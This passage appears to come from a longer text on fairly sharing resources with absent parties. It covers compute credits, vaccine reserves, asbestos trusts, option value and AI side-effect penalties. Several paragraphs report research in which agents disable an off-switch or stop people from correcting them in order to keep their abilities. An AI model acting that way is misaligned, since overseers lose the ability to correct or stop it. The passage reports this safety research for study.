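Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, reached 62.5% with a simpler system. Each lab starts with as many credits as its fair share of days, so one of ten labs has 10 credits for 100 days. Every day, each lab either asks for the cluster or doesn't, and the system picks at random among those that ask. If k labs asked, the winner pays

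(8/3) × k/(k + 1)

credits. This is 1.33 if nobody else asked, 1.78 if one other lab did and 2 if two others did. To secure the guarantee, a lab asks only on the days when it needs the cluster most.

Suppose the other labs want to shut out one lab with a small share, and arrange for one of them to ask every day. They pay 1.33 credits on most days, so their combined credits run out after three quarters of the period. Until then, the small lab wins half of its requests. After that, it wins them all, for a total of

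0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

If two rivals ask every day, the small lab wins only a third of its requests at first, but the rivals pay more and use up their budgets after nine sixteenths of the period. Overall, the lab still wins 0.625 of its requests, the same as with one rival. The price rises with the number of requests by just enough that many rivals can't crowd a lab out more effectively than one can.

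The most recent result uses an ordinary auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid in credits. In *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, Csóka (2026) proves that over many rounds, each of n equal parties can secure a *fair floor*, the average amount it would get if it shared the resource with n − 1 copies of itself and the one with the greatest need always won. With two parties and needs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor is 1/3 per round and the ideal utility is 3/8, so each party secures 89% of its ideal. The floor is always at least 1 − 1/e of the ideal, so this auction reaches the limit that earlier work had approached. To secure the floor, a party has to know how its own needs vary and adjust its bids to the credits and time that remain.

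Credits suit a robotics team that is often away, because it keeps its credits while the others spend theirs. But these guarantees assume that there are many rounds and that needs vary independently from one round to the next. A team that needs machines for ten days after a single field trial can't rely on the guarantees.

The size of each item also matters when the parties are known but the items appear one at a time. *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division* (2025) cites a proof that with three or more parties, no rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the *maximin share*, which is what a party could secure by sorting the items into n bundles, one per party, and taking the worst. But *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) shows that a randomized rule can, with high probability, give everyone nearly 1/n of the total value if the sequence of items doesn't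 react to the rule's random choices and no single item is too large compared with that share. An agent can therefore protect shares more easily if it divides machine time into small blocks.

### Reserved vaccines and the order of filling

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some health authorities reserved part of their supply for groups that might otherwise have missed out. Massachusetts set aside an extra 20% of vaccine doses for the communities the disease had hit hardest. Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez had proposed such reserves in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2020). Many hospital guidelines ranked all patients on a single scale, so a group whose members tended to score low could end up with almost nothing. A reserve system instead divides the supply into categories, such as essential workers, disadvantaged areas and an open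 category, each with its own order of priority.

Many people qualify for more than one category, so the result depends on which category the authority fills first. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators, four of them reserved for essential workers. It ranks 20 patients by medical priority, and the essential workers are in places 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20.

| Rule | Essential workers who get a ventilator | Number |
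|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 2, 5, 8 | 3 |
| Reserved ventilators first | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 4 |
| Open ventilators first | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 | 6 |

The hospital could describe either of two policies as a 40% reserve. If it fills the reserved ventilators first, they go mostly to essential workers who would have got one anyway, and the reserve adds only one person. If it fills the open ones first, workers 2 and 5 get theirs from the open category, and all four reserved ventilators go to workers further down the list.

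The order in which places are filled can make a reserve almost meaningless without anyone noticing. Boston's public schools used to reserve half of their places for children who lived within walking distance. In *Reserve Design* (2018), Dur, Kominers, Pathak and Sönmez found that because the city filled the reserved places first, the outcome was nearly the same as with no reserve. Families on both sides of the debate had believed that the policy gave local children a large advantage.

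When an absent team comes back in stages, an agent again has to choose whether to fill each request from the team's reserve or from the open days. Suppose it has reserved 50 machine-days for the robotics team, and the team asks for 20 while open days are still available. Taking the 20 from the reserve leaves 30 in it, whereas taking them from the open days leaves all 50, so the team could end up with 70. An agent that wants to guarantee an equal share should take them from the reserve. Taking them from the open days makes sense only if the institute intends the reserve to be added to whatever the team wins in open competition.

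Pathak and colleagues also let other patients receive any reserved units that the intended group doesn't want. Without such a release rule, a ventilator could go unused while a patient outside the group needs it.

### Asbestos trusts and future claimants

American asbestos trusts hold money for people who don't yet know they will need it. Diseases caused by asbestos can take decades to appear, so when an asbestos company goes bankrupt, it owes money to people who are already ill and to others who will fall ill much later. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The court appointed a lawyer, Leon Silverman, to negotiate for the future claimants, and the resulting trust began operating in 1988.

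In 1994 Congress wrote a similar arrangement into section 524(g) of the US Bankruptcy Code. The court must appoint a representative for future claimants, and the trust must provide reasonable assurance that it can pay present and future claims of the same kind in much the same way.

The Manville trust's own record shows how hard this is. The table gives the percentage of a claim's agreed value that the trust has paid:

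| Period | Payment percentage |
|---|---|
| From 1988 | 100% |
| From 1995 | 10% |
| From 2001 | 5% |
| From 2008 | 7.5% |
| More recently | 5.1% |

The trust's planners expected at most about 100,000 claims over its whole life, but it received more than that within a few years. By 1990 it was short of cash, and a court halted most payments. When payments resumed in 1995, someone whose illness had an agreed value of $100,000 got $10,000. A person with the same illness who had settled early could have received the full amount.

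The future claimants had a representative throughout the negotiations. The trust still failed them because the forecast was too low and it paid early claims as if the forecast were certain. Suppose a fund has 100 to pay out and expects claims of 100, but claims eventually reach 400. Equal payment would have given each claimant 25% of their claim. If the trust pays the first 80 of claims in full before it discovers the error, it has 20 left for the remaining 320, or about 6% of each claim.

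The trust set the later percentages by a better method. It now divides the money it has by the total value of the claims it expects, pays everyone that fraction of their claim, and revises the fraction when the forecast changes. Errors are easier to repair if the percentage starts too low, because a trust can send past claimants more money but can hardly ask sick people to return it. An agent can copy this by granting the present teams somewhat less than their share at first and adding to it later, which the model of Kash and colleagues allows. But it can't wait as long as a trust can, because unused machine-days are lost, whereas money in a trust can earn interest.

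Bankrupt companies usually propose the person who will represent absent claimants, and critics, including the US Justice Department, have questioned whether that person is independent enough. An agent could face similar pressure if it estimates an absent team's needs while the teams that are present press it for more machines.

### The objection that equal shares ignore need

If the field trial failed, the 50 reserved days are wasted. If it went very well, the robotics team may need 90 days and still get only 50. The equal split serves the parties badly in both cases. *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about food. Giving everyone an equal amount is inefficient when some people need less than that and others need more.

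Their solution for a single resource is to raise everyone's allocation together, stopping for each person when their need is met. If the present teams need 90 days and the robotics team needs 20, the robotics team gets 20 and the present teams get the remaining 80. Nobody envies anyone else's share, and no days are wasted. But the agent has to know both needs, so it can follow this method only if the robotics team answers while the surplus days are still usable. The reply to the objection is therefore much stronger where reserved days are easy to release.

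The agent can also give larger shares to parties that are likely to need more. Lin, Hall and colleagues let a large research group have a larger share than a small one, and all the guarantees for credits still hold when shares are unequal. If the robotics team had a weight of 30%, the agent would reserve 30 days. The institute should fix these weights before anyone knows what they need this month, and base them on something hard to manipulate, such as staff numbers.

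A defender of equal shares can add that the agent doesn't know how much each party needs, and that asking invites exaggeration, as Ai2 found with its users' priority labels. A team can't enlarge an equal share by exaggerating its need. This argument is weaker when the agent has independent evidence of need, such as the amount of data a field trial produced.

Asbestos trusts combine equality with need in another way. They assign a higher value to a fatal cancer than to a mild lung condition, but pay the same percentage of each value. An agent could likewise meet the same fraction of every party's need. If the present teams need 100 days and the agent expects the robotics team to need 45, it can meet 100/145, or 69%, of each claim and reserve 31 days. If it expects 90, it can meet 53% and reserve 47. But this method again relies on a forecast, and the Manville trust's early claimants gained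 at the expense of later ones because the trust's forecast was wrong.

The agent can limit this risk by guaranteeing each party a small equal share and dividing the rest by need. If it guarantees the robotics team 20 machine-days, the team could still use two machines for the full ten days even if the agent wrongly forecasts that it needs none.

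## Keeping options open when it is unknown what people want

A guaranteed share of 20 machine-days helps the robotics team little if they are days the team can't use well. When the agent doesn't know what an absent principal will want, it can arrange whatever it leaves free to suit many different requests.

Suppose the robotics team will need either three machines for the whole ten days or all ten machines for a single day, and the two are equally likely. The agent could leave machines free in several ways:

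| What the agent leaves free | Machine-days | Three machines for ten days | Ten machines for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four machines throughout | 40 | Yes | No |
| All ten machines for the last four days | 40 | No | Yes |
| Three machines throughout and the other seven on the last day | 37 | Yes | Yes |

The third arrangement serves either request. It also gives the current teams three more days than the other two arrangements, provided their jobs fit around it.

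### Option value

*Option value* is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Economists developed the idea for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a wilderness that a developer could build on but never restore. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, building now removes the chance to act on what they learn. Someone who compares only today's best estimates of the benefits will therefore build too readily. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) presents a similar result.

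The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn more. One of its examples of irreversibility is equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. If the robotics team will never answer, the third condition fails, and the agent gains nothing by keeping its options open for the answer.

The argument also depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would come with time, whatever the developer decided. But an agent may have to offer a team something and watch how the team uses it, so acting early could be the best way to learn. The argument is more complicated when the decision is a matter of degree, such as how many acres to build on. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had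 recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to give up benefits now for greater benefits later.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options first and pick one item from it later, much as diners choose a restaurant before they know what they will feel like eating. Someone who values flexibility never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes Kreps's result as a formula. In words, the value of a menu is

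the sum, over all possible tastes, of (weight of the taste) × (value of the best item on the menu for that taste).

In the scheduling example, each request has a weight of one half. If meeting a request is worth 1, the first two arrangements are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 1. An option adds value only if someone with one of the possible tastes would pick it, so the number of options is a poor measure of an arrangement's value. A fourth arrangement that allowed twenty start times for the same three-machine job would still be worth only 0.5.

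### An objective that arrives later

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an AI agent work towards the same objective, but only the person knows what it is. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study a version called a *delayed specification assistance game*, in which the person reveals the objective after a delay. One of their examples is an Uber driver with no passenger, who is better off waiting near many likely customers. Another is a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before any customers arrive.

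Once the agent knows the objective, it should pursue it. Before then, its expected total reward depends on the reward it collects while it waits, averaged over the possible objectives, and on its ability to pursue whichever objective the person later names. The agent should consider only the first part if the person will never name an objective, or if every available action leaves it equally able to pursue all of them. If every action yields the same average reward during the wait, the agent should consider only how well it will be able to pursue the objective later.

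The result is simplest when the chance of being told is the same in every period. Call this chance p, and let γ be the discount factor, the value of a reward next period as a fraction of its value now. For any state of the world s, let R(s) be the reward it brings this period, averaged over the possible objectives. Let V(s) be the most the agent could collect from s onwards if someone told it the objective now, again averaged over the objectives. Turner and colleagues prove that, until the agent is told, it acts optimally if it maximises the score

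(1 − p) × R(s) + p × V(s)

added up over time, with a discount factor of (1 − p) × γ.

With probability p, the message arrives and the agent collects V(s). Otherwise, it collects R(s) and faces the same situation next period. The discount factor is smaller because the wait may be over by then.

An agent that knows only the average wait can set p to 1 divided by that wait, so p is 0.2 if the average wait is five periods. Planning around a hidden objective is extremely hard in general, but the theorem lets the agent treat the score as an ordinary reward and use standard planning methods.

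The game makes the strong assumptions that the person reveals the whole objective in one message and that the timing of the message doesn't depend on what the agent does or what the person wants. The robotics team's timing might depend on what it wants, because a team busy with a successful trial could take longer to reply. The agent should then revise its odds as the silence continues, so a single fixed score would no longer be enough.

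### A convertible room

Suppose an institute's agent must fit out an empty room before a visiting researcher has said what she wants. She is equally likely to want a lecture room or a laboratory. A specialised room is worth 1 per period if it is the kind she wants and 0 if it isn't, and nobody can change it afterwards. A flexible room is worth 0.4 per period whichever kind she wants. Once she answers, the agent can convert the flexible room to that kind by the next period, at no charge. The discount factor is 0.9, so a value of 1 in every period adds up to 10. The chance that she answers in any given period is 0.2.

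| | Specialised room | Flexible room |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward this period, R | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average total if told now, V | 5 | 0.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Score, 0.8 × R + 0.2 × V | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Total value | 5.0 | 7.9 |

The last row adds up the score over all future periods with a discount factor of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which means dividing the score by 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

The flexible room wins even when the answer is likely to take a long time. In each period of waiting it gives up an average of 0.1. When the answer comes, the flexible room will pay 10 from the next period on, against an average of 5 for the specialised room, and after discounting the difference is worth 4.5. Flexibility is therefore better whenever

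4.5 × p > 0.1,

that is, whenever p exceeds about 2.2%. At that level the average wait is 45 periods.

Assuming that conversion is free favors the flexible room. If converting the room costs c, the flexible room's total falls by 0.64 × c, and at p = 0.2 it remains the better choice only while c is below about 4.4 periods of full use. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out that an agent needs to know the cost of undoing an action as well as whether it can be undone. The paper defines an optimistic cost, which assumes the least costly way back, and a pessimistic cost, which assumes the most costly. If a conversion normally costs 2 but could cost 6 when a contractor lets the institute down, the optimistic cost is below the limit and the pessimistic cost is above it. An agent that chooses by average outcome would also need to know how likely each cost is.

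Developers have started to label AI agents' actions by reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how far an agent can undo their effects on the world. The agent can always discard the contents of its working memory, but a change to the world may be permanent. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a register in which people declare how reversible each action is, so that software can look up the answer without asking a model to judge, though whoever writes the entry still has to judge. An entry for "book the room" would also have to account for who else might have wanted the room, since cancelling the booking doesn't help a team that has already gone elsewhere.

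### Penalising changes in ability

To use the theorem, the agent needs a list of possible objectives with odds for each. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) had earlier proposed a method, *attainable utility preservation*, that doesn't need such a list. The agent pursues its main task but is penalized when an action changes how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary objectives. The designer picks these objectives and can even generate them at random.

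For each auxiliary objective, the agent compares the total reward it could still collect after taking the action with the total it could collect after doing nothing for one step. It adds up the differences, counting gains as well as losses, and divides the sum by its total ability after doing nothing. The reward for the action becomes

task reward − λ × (sum of changes) / (total ability after doing nothing),

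where λ sets how cautious the agent is.

In the room example, the auxiliary objectives could be lectures and laboratory work. If the agent does nothing, the room stays flexible and could bring in 9.4 for either objective, and these two figures sum to 18.8. If the agent fits it out for lectures, the figure for lectures rises to 10 and the one for laboratory work falls to 0. The changes add up to 0.6 + 9.4 = 10, so the penalty is λ × 10/18.8, or about 0.53λ. Specialising brings in an average of 0.1 more per period, worth 1 in total, so the agent leaves the room flexible only if λ is above about 1.9.

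This calculation leaves out the chance that the researcher will answer, so the designer has to allow for it when choosing λ. The 2022 paper offers some guidance by showing that an agent can solve the delayed game with a penalty, applied every period, for ability lost compared with doing nothing, and that the right weight for this penalty is p/(1 − p). But Turner and colleagues did not show that attainable utility preservation itself solves the game.

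Gains in ability are penalised as well as losses because an agent can gain ability by escaping control. If it expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch lets it pursue nearly every objective better, and a penalty on losses alone would do nothing to stop it. In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small worlds of squares in which an agent moves one step at a time. The full method got the best outcome in all five, where it avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. Another version, which compared each outcome with the starting state instead of with doing nothing, blocked the pallet because it treated any change in the world as damage.

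As few as five random auxiliary objectives were enough to detect a loss of options. A crate stuck in a corner makes many different goals harder to reach, so almost any sample of goals will include some that are affected.

The 2022 paper used two of these worlds again to test the method when the true objective arrives late. A conservative agent, which used the penalty, and an ordinary agent each acted for ten steps without knowing the true objective. The researchers then scored what each had collected and how well it could do from there. They repeated this for 1,000 random objectives, the objective the designer had in mind (reach the goal without the side effect), and its exact opposite.

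| Result for the conservative agent | World with the crate | World with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random objectives on which it scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Average advantage on random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage on random objectives | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage on the intended objective | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage on the opposite objective | −2 | −20 |

On random objectives in the world with the person, the conservative agent did no better than the ordinary one about half the time. Its small average advantage came from a minority of large wins. The researchers could not explain why the two worlds differed. The large advantages on the intended objective are less surprising, since the researchers designed the method to pass exactly those cases. The last row is better evidence for the method, because the agent kept almost all of its ability to do the opposite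 of what the designer wanted.

These worlds were very small. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has since extended assistance games to about 10^400 possible goals, from around ten or fewer in earlier work.

### Rewarding future tasks

An agent can also be rewarded for keeping future tasks possible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which the agent imagines being given another task in the same surroundings after it finishes the current one. Each imagined task is to reach a particular state of the world, and every state is equally likely to be the target. If the agent would need n steps to get there, the task adds γⁿ to its score, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent therefore gets more credit for tasks that remain easy and none for those that have become impossible.

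Rewarding the agent only for being able to return to its starting point would be simpler, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this fails when the task itself requires something irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette loses the whole reward with the first egg, and then has no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. An agent that divides machine-days has much the same problem because it can't recover any day it grants, so it needs a measure of how much each grant reduces the remaining options.

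Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible can lead it to interfere with people who are using things up. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so the agent can earn more reward by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a *baseline*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent is rewarded for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible under the baseline. If a task would take three steps by default and the agent's actions reduce this to two, it still gets the reward for a three-step task. If its actions raise the number to five, it gets the reward for a five-step task.

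They compared the methods in several gridworlds. In one, a person is waiting for sushi at the end of a conveyor belt. The others tempt the agent to break a vase or to trap boxes where nobody can move them. The table shows how often each agent did the wrong thing per attempt:

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
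| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated their rewards exactly. When a neural network estimated the rewards instead, as larger worlds would require, the agent with a baseline still took the sushi in about 5% of attempts and trapped the box in 22%. The proof that a baseline removes the incentive to interfere covers only worlds without chance events.

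Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to others, and for an agent that allocates a shared resource, this choice largely determines how much it reserves. Either of two defaults could pass for "doing nothing". If the agent issues no schedule by default, all ten machines stay free, and every grant to a present team counts as damage to future tasks. If the present teams get everything they asked for by default, the robotics team already has no machines, so the agent gets no credit for keeping any for it.

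### Scoring other people's futures

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) has the agent score how well other people could do after it finishes. The agent starts with a set of *value functions*, each of which gives the total reward someone could expect from any state. The functions may belong to different people or describe different things that one person might want. When the agent finishes, it multiplies the average of these values by a "caring coefficient" α and adds the result to its own reward. The functions can allow for people who have different abilities from the agent or who act imperfectly, so the agent can take account of a door that it can open and they can't.

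In the main test, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that needs a key, and there is only one key. Each agent loses a point per step. In the version where both act at the same time, the second agent follows a fixed routine and the first learns what to do:

| Caring coefficient α | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
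| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

An agent that gives no weight to the other agent's interests takes the key when it leaves. With even a small weight, it spends one extra step putting the key back, which saves the other agent 90 points. With a weight above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, but this doesn't increase the total. Most of the benefit therefore comes from small courtesies, which an institute could get without first settling exactly how much weight its agent should give to others.

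The agent can combine the value functions in other ways. In another example, it has to leave a doll somewhere for people who will arrive through different doors. If it maximises their average value, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the lowest value, it chooses the best spot for whoever has furthest to walk. A third version gives credit for avoiding harm but none for improvements, so the agent leaves the doll where it found it, since moving it would make one person worse off. The first two match the choice between planning for the average and planning for the worst case when deciding how large a reserve to keep. The agent faces the same choice when deciding which kinds of options to keep.

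The method requires much more information than using random auxiliary objectives does. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't try to show where the value functions would come from, and they acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. The agent can also have a reason never to finish if it expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind.

### Several principals

In 2021 Turner sketched a form of attainable utility preservation for an agent that serves several principals. In a two-principal example, one values only tea and the other only coffee. The agent starts by making one cup of each per period, and it can switch permanently to making two cups of tea or two of coffee. If the principals share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that any efficient agreement between them amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their interests.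 Unless the weights are exactly equal, the agent should then switch at once, and permanently, to the drink preferred by the principal with more weight.

This could be a mistake even for the principal who gets their way. Suppose the tea drinker may find a diamond that the coffee drinker would value at 1,000 cups. The tea drinker can trade the diamond for control of the agent if the agent can still make tea, but has no reason to do so if the agent has already switched to coffee.

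Turner's proposal is that the agent act as if its principals will renegotiate. The agent adds up what the principals get now, using the agreed weights. To this it adds p/(1 − p) times the weighted sum of what it could do for each of them if it later had to serve that one alone. Here p is the chance of a new instruction in any period. With a discount factor of 0.9 and p = 0.2, the scores are:

| Coffee drinker's weight | Score for making both drinks | Score for switching to coffee |
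|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| 0.8 | 5.75 | 5.60 |
| 0.9 | 5.75 | 6.30 |

The agent still makes both drinks at a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, but at 0.9 it makes only coffee. A principal with a tenth of the weight therefore gets no protection, even though the rule is meant to preserve options for everyone. An institute that wanted its agent to protect small or newly arrived teams would have to add something like a guaranteed share.

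Turner described this as a first attempt, after less than 20 hours of thought over a few weeks, and listed several gaps. The method doesn't specify what each principal wants. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will accept new instructions, and if the agent won't, its ability to serve someone doesn't help them. The method covers only one agent, and an agent that could make tea itself might still prevent another agent from doing so. Turner had given little thought to cases with more than two principals.

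He also noted a problem with the theory behind it. The delayed game has one true objective that the agent doesn't yet know, but several principals have several objectives that all count at once. When some principals are absent, the agent can get around this by treating each possible objective as the sum of everyone's interests, with the present teams' part known and only the robotics team's part varying. The true objective is then a single sum with one unknown term, and the theorem applies as long as its assumptions about the message hold.

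### Whose options the agent preserves

Attainable utility preservation and the reward for future tasks both measure what the agent could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), on how neural networks could learn to care for people, objects that these methods protect "the agent's own options". The paper instead requires the agent to treat the person in its care acceptably, and lets it pursue its own objective only within that constraint.

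In the room example, the flexible room is worth 7.9 only if somebody converts it once the researcher has answered. Suppose only the agent can order the work, and the institute may have replaced the agent by then. If nobody converts the room, it keeps yielding 0.4 per period, or 4 in total. The flexible room is better than the specialised one only if the researcher has at least a 26% chance of getting it converted. An agent that valued the room by its own ability to order the work would leave this chance out of its estimate.

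Turner has accepted that preserving the agent's options doesn't by itself preserve anyone else's. He answers that people keep their options if the agent keeps its own and lets them direct it freely. That is a reasonable reply for principals who can give the agent instructions, but a much weaker one for a researcher who joins next month and doesn't know the agent exists.

Measuring people's options directly is possible, but it raises the question of which people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that everyone else finds it harder to meet. They measure a person's *empowerment*, meaning how much that person's actions affect what happens next. They then trained assistants to help one user in small gridworlds that also contained a bystander. Some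 assistants tried to maximise the user's empowerment, while others tried to work out the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random:

| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
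| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants that kept the user's options open did less harm than those that pursued a particular goal, and the difference was greatest when the assistant had the most power. But even the lowest harm figure is over a quarter. An agent that kept many options open for the robotics team could likewise make the present teams' options worse.

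Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. Among 106 layouts in which the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected noticeably less reward. The researchers gave both people's empowerment equal weight and say there is no obvious way to choose the right weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic.

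### Power and interference

The more an agent controls, the more objectives it can serve. An agent that granted nobody any machines would keep the most options open for later, and it would keep them more securely if other people couldn't overrule it. Turner and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it to better pursue its current objective. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people's message always reaches the agent.

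Penalising gains in ability removes much of this temptation, as the off-switch test showed. But it would also discourage an agent from helping absent people in some of the most useful ways. Suppose the institute's agent could install a sliding wall that lets any room serve as a lecture room or a laboratory. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the agent for this, because the wall would greatly increase what it could do for future visitors. Krakovna's baseline would neither penalise nor reward the wall. An institute that wants its agent to create options has to weaken the penalty on gains in ability and find another way to keep the agent from taking control of things in the name of people who haven't arrived.

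Giving weight to one person's interests can also lead the agent to interfere with another person. In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, somebody's garden lies on the shortest path to an exit. If the agent gives the owner's interests a little weight, it walks around the garden. With ten times that weight, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third person to take the long way too. A large reserve for the robotics team could similarly get in the way of present teams, and the agent would account for this only if it scored their futures as well.

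Counting options can miss harm altogether. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. The vase breaks, but the agent's empowerment, a measure of how many futures it can control, could stay the same. An agent that gave up three free machines in the first week to get three in the second could make the same mistake if the robotics team's deadline fell in between.

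### Which objectives the agent imagines

The flexible room is worth 7.9 whether the researcher turns out to want lectures or laboratory work. A lecture room is worth 10 times the probability that the researcher wants one. If that probability is above 79%, the agent should build the lecture room at once, and if it is below 21%, the agent should build the laboratory. In between, it should keep the room flexible. The theorem does not help estimate this probability. Turner and colleagues concede that uncertainty about objectives is itself hard to specify, but they hope that methods such as attainable utility preservation will work reasonably well without a precise specification.

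Random objectives worked in the gridworlds because the same actions counted as damage under most of them. But in allocation, a machine-day that goes to one team is lost to another, so the grant will be good under some random objectives and bad under others. The agent will learn little from averaging over them about what the robotics team is likely to need. Even sparse records of what similar teams have asked for would be a better source.

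The most serious errors come from uses that the agent never thought of. Suppose it could also leave the room empty. An empty room has no value until the researcher answers, but the agent can then turn it into anything, so it is worth 6.4 in total. An agent that considers only lectures and laboratory work will prefer the flexible room, which it values at 7.9. Now suppose the researcher may want a recording studio, for which the flexible room is useless both before and after she answers. If the chance of this is above 18%, the flexible room is worth less than 6.4 and the agent should have left the room empty.

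Economists have tried to allow for such surprises. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, extends Kreps's theory, which Kreps later reinterpreted as a model of unforeseen contingencies. On that reading, someone can want a larger menu without being able to name the circumstances in which they would need it. Similarly, the agent could give a weight to "none of the uses on my list" and add that weight to the score of any arrangement that leaves things largely untouched. It would have to guess the weight, but it could use past visitors' requests as a guide. If one in five had asked for something that nobody at the institute had expected, the agent would have reason to leave the room empty.

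## What the choice between these rules turns on

Four of the five approaches give a specific amount to reserve in the compute example. The fifth, keeping many uses possible, makes no difference there because the machine-days are interchangeable.

| Rule | Days reserved | Average total if demand is 0 to 90 | Lowest fraction of the hindsight optimum | Average total if demand is really 0 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
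| Serve those present | 0 | 100 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Worst-case guarantee | 40 | 153.3 | 0.60 | 105 |
| Equal share | 50 | 158.3 | 0.50 | 95 |
| Littlewood's rule | 60 | 160 | 0.40 | 85 |

The averages treat every demand in the range as equally likely, and the lowest fractions allow any demand from 0 to 100. If the forecast of 0 to 90 is right, the three reserves yield totals within 7 of one another, and each total beats the one with no reserve by more than 50. An institute that trusts its forecast therefore has little reason to argue over whether to reserve 40 days or 60.

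### How far to trust the forecast

If the agent expects demand of up to 90 days but the true limit is 30, its reserve of 60 days does worse than no reserve. With an accurate forecast, it would have reserved 20 days and averaged 120. A forecast that is too low also loses value. If demand is really between 60 and 90 days, a reserve of 40 days yields 180, while the best reserve, 80 days, yields 240.

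The agent can check a reserve against past use. A reserve is better than no reserve if the absent team uses more than a third of it on average, such as more than 20 of 60 reserved days.

*Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues, 2019) simulated ticket sales with wrong forecasts and measured how much revenue changed when the seller corrected them. When the seller set its protection levels with Belobaba's joint method, correcting for demand 25% below the forecast raised revenue by 7.5% on average, but correcting for demand 25% above it lowered revenue by 4.2%. The method already reserved too many seats, and the low forecast had partly offset this. With a version of the method that allows for customers who buy the cheapest ticket on offer, corrections in both directions raised revenue by about 7%. An institute should therefore test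 its forecast and its reserve rule together, since errors in one can hide errors in the other.

Some forecasting errors are easy to anticipate. Rennie and colleagues also searched 1,387 booking records from Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, for departures with unusual demand. They found 66, and 30 of these coincided with public holidays or other known events.

More records of past demand don't always help an agent set its reserve. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to protect. Some full-fare customers will buy a cheap ticket if they can, so cheap tickets reduce full-fare sales. The airline then protects fewer seats, sells more cheap tickets and records even fewer full-fare sales. A reserve of machine-days could shrink in the same way. If teams find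 it too small to rely on, they will submit rough requests early, and the agent will see less late demand and cut the reserve again. The agent could check for this by asking early claimants whether they would have preferred to wait.

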